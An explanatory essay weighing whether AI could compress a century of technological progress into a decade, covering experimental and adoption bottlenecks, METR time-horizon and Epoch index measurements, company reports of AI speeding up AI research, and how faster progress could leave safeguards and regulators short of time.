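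Progress in particle physics can be delayed by the time it takes to build equipment. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964. The European laboratory CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, first circulated a beam in it in 2008, and announced the particle's discovery in 2012. For most of those 48 years, physicists lacked a machine powerful enough to test the prediction. Better theorists would not have shortened the wait much, though better engineers might have.

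The first reply in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is that progress will be uneven, with the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation. Benjamin Jones agrees that superintelligence could enormously multiply progress in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. This reply is well supported, but it means accepting the objection for the slow fields.

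That concession affects much of Bostrom's list of technologies. Proving that a treatment adds thirty healthy years to people's lives takes decades, unless doctors can rely on an early sign, such as a blood test. Settling other star systems takes longer still, because even light takes more than four years to reach the nearest one. A superintelligence might invent both technologies within a few years of its creation, but nobody would know for a long time whether the treatment worked.

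Another reply is that plentiful thinking would produce better experiments. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a machine that could identify the successful drugs in advance would get about ten times as many successes from the same number of trials. Each trial would still take as long. We can only guess how well anyone could predict the failures by reasoning alone, because many drugs fail for reasons nobody understood beforehand.

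There is better evidence that organization can shorten trials. Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Companies overlapped stages they usually complete one at a time, and built up production before they had results. The epidemic also helped, because within months it had infected enough volunteers to show that the vaccines worked. Trials of a vaccine against a rare disease, or of a drug for a disease that develops over twenty years, would not have that advantage.

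Simulation has already replaced some experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system, often predicts in minutes a protein shape that would take a laboratory months or years to determine. But it learned from tens of thousands of structures that experimenters had worked out over decades. As Jones points out, a protein's behavior also depends on chemical changes after it forms, so a drug designer needs to know more than its shape. No simulation yet predicts a new drug's effects on a whole person well enough to replace a trial.

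The most ambitious reply is that robots will build the equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster research to lead to explosive industrial expansion. If robots could build laboratories, power stations and more robots, a shortage of equipment would hold research back only until they had built enough. This is conjecture, since no industry has yet reproduced itself without a great deal of human labor. More equipment also wouldn't speed up every slow experiment. Robots could build a hundred accelerators at once, but a study of aging in mice would take as long as before.

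### Invention comes first and use comes later

An invention changes little until people use it. This is the central point of "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. Adoption depends on training, regulation and the reorganization of work, so it is usually the slowest of the three, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its abilities improve quickly.

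The history of electricity shows how the need to reorganize businesses can delay a technology's effects. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but as Charles Jones notes, electrification took another fifty years to transform factories and cities. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) quotes a description of the electric factory as "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reports that earlier technological revolutions generally appeared in economic data years or decades later, after businesses had adapted.

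A long delay between invention and adoption doesn't necessarily prevent compression, however. Suppose inventions arrive evenly over a century and each takes 40 years to come into wide use. People adopt them between years 40 and 140. If machines make all the same inventions in the first ten years and the delay stays at 40 years, people adopt them between years 40 and 50. Daily life still goes through a century of change in a decade, starting 40 years after the first invention.

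The outcome is different if a society can absorb only a limited amount of change at once. Regulators can review only so many drugs, workers can learn only so many new systems, and companies can rebuild only so many factories. If people can't adopt more technologies each year than they do now, a century's worth of inventions will still take a century to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggest that both effects occur. Each technology is adopted slowly, and the institutions that slow it down, such as hospitals and regulators, would have to deal with many technologies at once.

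Someone who expects superintelligence could reply that the adopters will change too. A company that machines run from the start has no habits to unlearn or staff to retrain, and it could take customers from slower rivals. Software also spreads faster than motors because nobody has to manufacture each copy. This argument is plausible for much of business, but nobody has tested it on a large scale, and it wouldn't apply where the law requires a human decision. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people stay in control of adoption, which is reasonable for the near future, but Bostrom's scenario puts that assumption in doubt.

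Most of what Bostrom said in the talk would still hold if adoption were slow. He said that a superintelligence could develop the technologies, but he didn't say when hospitals or households would have them. Slow adoption would make his claim wrong only if he meant that ordinary life would go through centuries of change as fast as research did.

Some inventions also matter before they spread. A new way of generating power changes the climate only after millions of people adopt it, whereas a single group can use a new weapon. Charles Jones makes a related point about weak links, which slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. Improving a chain means strengthening nearly every link, but damaging one is enough to break it. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system.

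### Judgment and experience

The remaining doubt is whether machines will soon think well enough to compress progress. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarizes a July 2026 interview with Toby Ord, a philosopher and researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Ord thinks that AI systems improving AI will probably not cause an intelligence explosion.

Ord mainly argues that AI research may be held back by work other than programming. AI systems are taking over the coding and the simpler experiments first. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, notice which conceptual problems matter, and invent new designs. Ord said that current systems had not shown these abilities. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it instant only doubles the pace. Ord thinks much depends on whether AI progress comes mostly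 from steady small improvements, which current systems may manage, or from rare ideas such as connectionism, the view that networks of simple units can produce intelligence.

He also explains why judgment might come late. AI systems improved quickly at mathematics and coding because in training they could attempt a problem many times and check each answer. Few other skills allow this. An AI system learning to run a profitable cafe this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Choosing a research direction seems more like running a cafe, since it can take years to find out whether the choice was good. However, decades of published research already record which directions succeeded, and an AI system can study all of it.

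Ord thinks progress might level off even if machines acquired every human research skill, as problems became more complex or approached fundamental limits. The software feedback loop would then fade. Most published estimates suggest otherwise, but they are too uncertain to refute him.

Ord's doubts about the loop leave much of MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast intact, because their conservative scenario doesn't depend on AI systems speeding up AI research. His argument about judgment could weaken that forecast more than his argument about leveling off, since copies of a researcher who can't choose a good problem would mostly do more of the routine work.

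Ord also argues that intelligence can't replace some kinds of experience. He compares a newly built superintelligence to a new graduate who may be cleverer than everyone at the company but has never lived through a recession. Some of what a senior manager or lawyer knows comes from events that happen once a decade, and making more copies of an AI doesn't let it experience events that haven't happened yet. He estimates, from judgment rather than measurement, that the gap between superintelligence and senior-level competence is anywhere from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. He grants that copies could shorten the gap by pooling what they learn or practicing in simulations.

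Experience of this kind probably matters more for running institutions than for inventing. A chemist can design a better battery without having lived through a business cycle, but engineers need to know how the battery behaves after fifteen years of use, which accelerated aging tests in a laboratory only partly show. So for invention, Ord's point about calendar time is largely about slow experiments.

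Ord still considers an intelligence explosion credible. He thinks that even without one, the possible speed-up makes self-improvement one of the biggest issues in AI. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. By transformative AI he means, among other things, a system that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress, a threshold far below the tenfold speed-up needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

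### Caps and delays

A task that machines never take over affects growth differently from one that they take over late. In Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole economy, if people always have to do 5 percent of the tasks, automating the other 95 percent raises output about 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which they set at 0.5 percent a year. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes, and the weak links only delay it.

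The delay could be short or very long. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti project that economic growth will reach only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. They call these numbers preliminary, and they estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They estimate that machines in business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that lead could be as small as 0.1 points.

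In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth by 2040 at 13 percent in the fastest scenario it discusses, but expects automation to come earlier than that scenario allows and growth to reach at least 30 percent as a result. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (2026), Cotra, an AI researcher, sees a good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of the hunter-gatherers. She likens this to 10,000 years of progress. Technology advanced very slowly for most of those years, so her comparison doesn't imply progress at 400 times the modern pace.

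Growth figures may not reveal which case applies until very late. In the slower scenario, the paths with and without a permanent weak link are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. To tell a cap from a delay, one has to look at the obstacles themselves:

| Limit | Effect on compression | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting that biology or physics requires | Caps it wherever each result depends on the last | Simulations or early signs that researchers can trust |
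| Too few laboratories and machines | Caps it for now | Robots that build equipment, which would turn the cap into a delay |
| A fixed wait before people adopt an invention | Delays the effects on daily life | Adopters that are machines themselves |
| A limited capacity to absorb change | Caps the pace of change in daily life but not of invention | Faster institutions, or fewer decisions that need people |
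| Poor research judgment in machines | Delays the start | Better training |
| Knowledge that comes only from rare events | Caps the few kinds of work that need it | Simulation, in part |

The time that biological and physical processes take is the hardest limit on invention to remove, and it varies greatly between fields. It hardly affects mathematics or software, so compressing progress there by a factor far above ten is possible once machines have good research judgment. In a field where each study takes five years and depends on the one before, researchers can complete only two in a decade, however many machines analyze the results.

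## What do the measurements up to 2026 show?

By late 2026, AI was clearly improving faster than before 2024, and it was probably speeding up AI research at one leading company. There is little evidence on whether it is speeding up technology in general. These are separate questions, though people often give them a single answer. AI could improve faster because companies spend more on chips and staff. It could also speed up AI research, where an experiment may take an afternoon, without shortening drug trials.

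### How long a task can AI do?

The most widely quoted measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success, *p*, from the time *t* that a person needs:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^m)

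Here *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and *m* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *m* is 0.6, a system with a horizon of ten hours succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 40 percent of twenty-hour tasks.

As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long a machine can work unattended. The people it times start each task without prior knowledge of the project, so an employee who had that knowledge would usually be quicker. The tasks also have clear goals that a program can check. Near its horizon, a system fails consistently on some tasks rather than randomly across all of them. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third,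 and had mixed results on the rest.

When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, it published doubling times for several periods:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR didn't retest the oldest models, so the top right figure combines old and new estimates.)

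Doubling has been faster in more recent periods. Progress may have accelerated continuously, or it may have changed pace once, around 2024. Garfinkel found the same ambiguity in economic history, where a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution can look like a long acceleration. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, whose doubling time keeps shrinking, but most of the faster period was still to come.

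In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, or about a third of a doubling, so it hardly affects the trend.

The shortage of long tasks matters much more. The set contains none over 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the other lengths are estimates. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full set but just over 7 on the tasks that METR keeps private. The choice of curve also affects the result. Counting all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowers its horizon to 9 hours, even though this improves its score. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, which lowers the estimate for long tasks.

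In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too low. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

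METR released a new version of the measure in November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Ord expected this weakness to hold back machine researchers.

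### A faster rate is not a rising rate

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many tests. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes it, estimates that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, although the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. In a later analysis, the institute found a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year.

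Progress on the index accelerated in 2024 from 8 points a year to 15, which raised the compression factor from 1 to about 1.9. The rate has held steady since then, so high new scores are not evidence of further acceleration. For the acceleration to continue at the same pace, the rate would have had to reach about 28 points a year by 2026 and 53 by 2028. The index gained nearly twice as many points in the two years up to April 2026 as in the two years before. If the rate holds, it will gain the same number again by April 2028.

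The timing suggests a single cause, the arrival of reasoning models. These let developers use much more reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that pass a check. A new method of this kind could raise the rate of progress once, after which the rate would stay at its new level.

The size of the acceleration depends on the scale, because an index point has no natural size. Epoch AI estimates that progress accelerated in 2024 by 90 percent on its index and 40 percent on METR's time horizons. As a rule of thumb, an extra five points on the index roughly doubles the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. At 14 points a year, that length doubles about every 4.3 months. Linear growth on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in task length.

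A total can also grow faster even when none of its parts does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of it. World growth sped up in a similar way in Hanson's model, when a faster mode outgrew a slower one. The trend in the best score can also speed up this way, when a company whose scores are improving faster takes the lead.

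### What the companies measure about themselves

Nearly all the data on AI's contribution to AI research come from the companies that sell the systems. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reported that its Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic described this as a step toward recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs its own successor, but said it had not reached that point.

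The share of code written by a model is a poor guide to the pace of research, because a model can write a lot of code for experiments that teach nobody anything. In September, Anthropic published an index of who leads its AI research and development. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

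OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. In the November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company estimated how often agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, succeeded at research tasks of different lengths:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
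|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

As interns, the agents would need plenty of direction, because they failed at about two-thirds of tasks that take most of a working day. Their success rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

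The improvement is still large. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. The tasks came from actual work rather than a fixed test, so some of the gain could come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

Researchers' own estimates of their productivity are much less reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In an earlier review of an Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) had criticized the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

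OpenAI asked its researchers a better question, namely what they would give up to keep the latest coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If 60 percent of a team with the agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is also based on opinion, but people tend to answer more carefully when they have to say what they would give up.

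### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic treats an AI-driven doubling of its pace of progress as a safety threshold, and in autumn 2026 outsiders began to dispute whether the company had reached it. In August the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning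 threshold.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September, still found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold.

On November 5, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. Its staff had interviewed researchers and examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October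 2025, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3.

Even if scores rise twice as fast, AI may not have made research twice as fast. METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the total speed-up is twofold, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is slightly short of a doubling, but the estimate is so uncertain that the company could have crossed that threshold months earlier or could still be well below it.

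METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. These findings are partly compatible, because companies also spend on staff, data and smaller experiments, but they make the 80 percent figure doubtful. Naam adds that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up, which is usually easier than leading. METR notes that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. It also notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

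Epoch's steady trend and Anthropic's acceleration can both be accurate, because Epoch measures public models and METR could also see unreleased ones. The system card for another Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, had reported an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Thezvi argues that the public models alone are consistent with no change apart from a jump with Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out. An acceleration may therefore not appear in public measures for months.

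Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would show competitors how to speed up. METR's assessment is the best evidence so far that AI is substantially speeding up AI research, but it covers only one company, and readers have to trust METR's judgment.

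Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because a year of faster progress is expected whether or not AI's effect on research is large enough for that. The difference appears later, when the rate either levels off or keeps rising. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the effect was about 60 percent of the size needed. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months but had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind several times during the investigation.

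### Why real work looks so much slower

Naam thinks the popular charts badly overstate what AI can do. He used data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own research. Models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes his allowance for vague instructions and faulty tools. Time horizons extrapolated from the index are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The people METR timed were new to each project, which might explain a tenfold gap but not gaps this large.

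Much of the rest could come from failures that have nothing to do with length. The system with the ten-hour horizon succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks. If 15 percent of real tasks failed however short they were, because the request was ambiguous or a tool broke, the system would have to succeed at 94 percent of the remaining tasks to reach 80 percent overall. With the same curve, it would do so only on tasks of about six minutes, so its 80 percent horizon would be ten times shorter even though its ability hadn't changed.

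This may also be why Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly than forecast between June and October, while its success rate on tasks of several hours roughly doubled or more between March and October. Better models help a lot with long tasks but less with vague requests. Which measure matters depends on how hard the work is to check. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if a researcher can see at a glance that an experiment failed, but it may take more of her time than it saves if she has to read all its code to find the mistake.

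Naam's figures are good evidence against the idea that AI can already do days of research unaided. They are weaker evidence against METR's finding about Anthropic, because people can work faster even with an assistant they have to correct. People at Anthropic told METR's researchers that progress came mainly from people using AI, not from AI working alone.

### Technology outside AI

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof shows only that a formal statement is true, so mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement expresses the intended theorem and decide whether the theorem is important.

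If the results hold up, a machine can produce new mathematics in quantity, but the results don't measure how many years of progress that amounts to. Mathematicians already publish tens of thousands of papers a year, so 722 more would be a small addition unless they included results that would otherwise have taken decades to reach. Mathematics is also the field where both sides of the argument about bottlenecks expect the largest gains.

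A possible case in cryptography is harder to assess. In early December, US government agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and the agencies referred to recent advances in code-breaking. Thezvi mentions this in *AI #197* as an example of AI gaining unexpected abilities, but postpones a full account until the situation is clearer. It is not evidence of compression until someone establishes what the advance was and who or what made it.

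Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Using the upper figure for coding, Amdahl's law would predict this result if about 64 percent of the work behind a release, such as deciding what to build, testing it and fixing complaints, still went at the old speed. Programmers may also have written more code for each release, or code that wasn't worth releasing. Either way, measuring only coding would have overstated the gain in releases more than fivefold.

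The missing downloads suggest that the time people have to try new software is also a limit. Software is one of the easiest fields to speed up. Programmers and mathematicians don't have to wait for a patient to recover or a material to corrode, so these results are weak evidence about fields where researchers do have to wait.

### How to recognize compression

If the historical claim is right and the gaps between major advances shrink by themselves, advances should be arriving more often in every field, whoever does the research. The accelerating curve through Modis's milestones has already failed that test. The conditional claim predicts great compression only once machines do research better and faster than people. People still chose most of the experiments in 2026, so ordinary growth outside AI is not evidence against the conditional claim. Rapid progress in AI does not prove it either.

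MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade would mean that technology advanced by about 15 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent. The forecast would be wrong if AI systems were doing most research and technology still advanced by only 2 or 3 percent a year after a decade. A doubling of the pace at one AI company is much smaller than a tenfold increase, and it is in the field where speeding up should be easiest.

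Several observations could separate compression from fast progress in a single field:

| Where to look | Fast progress in one field | Compression across technology |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Much more code, few more products that people use | Many more useful products from the same number of people |
| Mathematics | Many correct theorems | Results that scientists and engineers put to use |
| Medicine | More candidate drugs, as many failures in trials | More candidates succeed, and reliable trials take less time |
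| Materials | More predicted compounds | More compounds that laboratories have made and factories can use |
| National statistics | Productivity grows at its usual rate | Productivity grows much faster for years, in many countries |

Each comparison has to account for changes in spending. If a drug company doubles its research budget and gets twice as many drugs, AI may have contributed nothing. The clearest test in AI research would be to hold the number of chips fixed and see whether progress still speeds up, because a software feedback loop should work without new hardware.

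National statistics will probably show compression last, because businesses take years to adopt inventions. The time between an idea and a confirmed result would shorten much sooner. In the earlier example of a drug that takes twelve years to develop, the six years before human trials would shrink first. A company could see that its candidates were ready for trials in two years instead of six, long before regulators had approved any of them.

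## Why would faster progress leave less time for safety?

Compressed progress is a problem for safety only because some things would stay slow. If everything ran ten times as fast, including human thought, engineers would invent a dangerous machine in a tenth of the time, but regulators would also write the rules in a tenth of the time. The same events would follow in the same order, and nobody would be any less safe. Under compressed progress, however, people would still have to read, argue and sleep. Elections would fall on the same dates, and a treaty would still need the consent of dozens of governments. Some mistakes would still take years to come to light.

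### The last century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 had happened in the decade after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Around 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours. (The real interval between fission and the bomb, from December 1938 to July 1945, was about 2,400 days, so 240 would be closer.)

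In the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on October 16, 1962, and announced a naval blockade of Cuba on October 22. At ten times the speed, those six days would shrink to about 14 hours. Many of his advisers had at first wanted to bomb the launch sites. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

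A weakness of this version of the thought experiment is that it speeds up politics along with technology. Negotiators thinking at ordinary speed wouldn't finish in 31 hours just because engineers worked faster. They would have to hurry only if the engineers' progress set the deadline. It partly did in the Cuban Missile Crisis, because Soviet crews were completing the launch sites while Kennedy's advisers talked.

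MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer an equivalent thought experiment that separates human speed from the speed of technology. Technology advances at its real historical pace, but everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. That is a tenth of a waking day of 16 hours and 40 minutes, so people have as little time to think about each new invention as if technology advanced ten times as fast. Kennedy's advisers would have had ten waking hours in those six days, while the Soviet crews' machines kept to the original schedule.

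Institutions that run on fixed schedules would have the same difficulty. At ten times the pace, a four-year presidential term would cover forty years' worth of technological change, as if the winner of the 1984 election had governed until the end of 2024 without facing the voters again.

### A race between a danger and a safeguard

A simple model shows how much slow work it takes to make a safeguard late. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions.

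Suppose that a danger is *W* years away at the old pace, and that a safeguard against it needs *L* years of work, starting today. A share *p* of that work cannot be accelerated. Everything else, including the research that leads to the danger, runs *s* times as fast. The danger then arrives after *W*/*s* years. The safeguard takes *pL* years for the slow part and (1 − *p*)*L*/*s* years for the rest, so it is ready in time only if

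L(p + (1 − p)/s) ≤ W/s

Solving for *p* gives the largest slow share that still leaves enough time:

p ≤ (W/L − 1)/(s − 1)

Suppose a danger is 20 years away and the safeguard against it needs 10 years of work. At the old pace, the safeguard is ready ten years early. At ten times the pace, the danger arrives in two years, and the safeguard is ready in time only if *p*, the share of the safeguard work that does not speed up, is below about 11 percent. If *p* is 30 percent, the safeguard takes 3.7 years and is 1.7 years late.

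| Speed-up | Danger arrives after | Largest slow share that leaves enough time | Safeguard with a 30% slow share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | Any | 10 years early |
| 2 times | 10 years | Any | 3.5 years early |
| 3 times | 6.7 years | 50% | 1.3 years early |
| 5 times | 4 years | 25% | 0.4 years late |
| 10 times | 2 years | 11% | 1.7 years late |
| 100 times | 0.2 years | 1% | 2.9 years late |

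A modest acceleration does no harm in this example because the safeguard started with a large margin. With a slow share of 30 percent, the margin runs out at a speed-up of about 4.3. Beyond that the delay grows, but it never exceeds three years, the time the slow part takes by itself.

If technology advanced ten times as fast, a safeguard that came 1.7 years late would leave people unprotected through as much progress as 17 years used to bring. Other dangers could appear during that gap, and their safeguards could be late too.

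If a safeguard takes more years to develop than remain before the danger arrives, it will be late even without any acceleration. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) thought that the work of keeping highly intelligent machines safe was large enough to justify serious research even if such machines were decades off. On that view, *L* might be measured in decades, which would leave little margin even at the old pace.

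The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because dangers also depend on slow steps. A new weapon may need a factory, and a new pathogen may need months of laboratory work. If a tenth of the 20 years leading to the danger can't be shortened either, the danger arrives after 20 × (0.1 + 0.9/10) = 3.8 years instead of two, slightly later than the safeguard that takes 3.7 years.

So the bottlenecks that limit compression also give people some protection from it. How much they protect people depends on whether they slow the danger or the safeguard more. The worst combination is a danger that is mostly software and a safeguard that depends mostly on agreement between people, such as a new method of attacking computers and an international treaty against using it.

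### Collingridge's dilemma

The model assumes that people know about the danger from the start, but often they don't. In *The social control of technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge (1980) argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, when it is still easy to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology may be too deeply embedded in the economy to change easily. He called this the dilemma of control.

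*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how a technology becomes harder to change as people and institutions adjust their behavior around it and groups form that have an interest in keeping it.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) fit the dilemma well. Chemists developed these gases in 1928 as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not warn until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and by then refrigeration, air conditioning and spray cans all depended on them. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the gases. The restrictions came late but still worked, which shows that the dilemma is a strong tendency that has exceptions.

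Between the moment when people understand a technology's harms and the moment when changing it becomes too costly, there may be a period in which they can act. Suppose that the harms become clear after 10 years and the technology becomes entrenched after 25, which leaves 15 years. The effect of compression depends on which of these two moments comes sooner:

| What speeds up tenfold | Harms are clear after | Technology is entrenched after | Time to act |
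|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 25 years | 15 years |
| Both | 1 year | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Only the spread of the technology | 10 years | 2.5 years | None |
| Only the discovery of harms | 1 year | 25 years | 24 years |

The third case is the most worrying. It applies to harms that develop slowly in bodies or in the atmosphere. CFCs, for example, take years to drift up to the ozone layer. If manufacturers had reached their 1974 output of CFCs within five years of inventing them, the gases would not have risen any faster, and people would have depended on them before the damage began.

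The last case shows that compression could also make the dilemma milder. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI over decades, and if other inventions spread as slowly, they will become entrenched no sooner than before. AI might also find their harms earlier, for instance by predicting what a new gas would do to the atmosphere. But slow adoption would not help against a new weapon.

Even if each decision gets its proper share of time, faster progress means more decisions each year. If one technology a year needs a decision and each leaves 15 years to act, regulators have 15 open cases and must settle one a year. At ten times the pace, ten technologies arrive each year and each leaves a year and a half. Regulators still have 15 open cases but must settle ten a year. They would need ten times the staff, or much faster methods, to do the work equally well.

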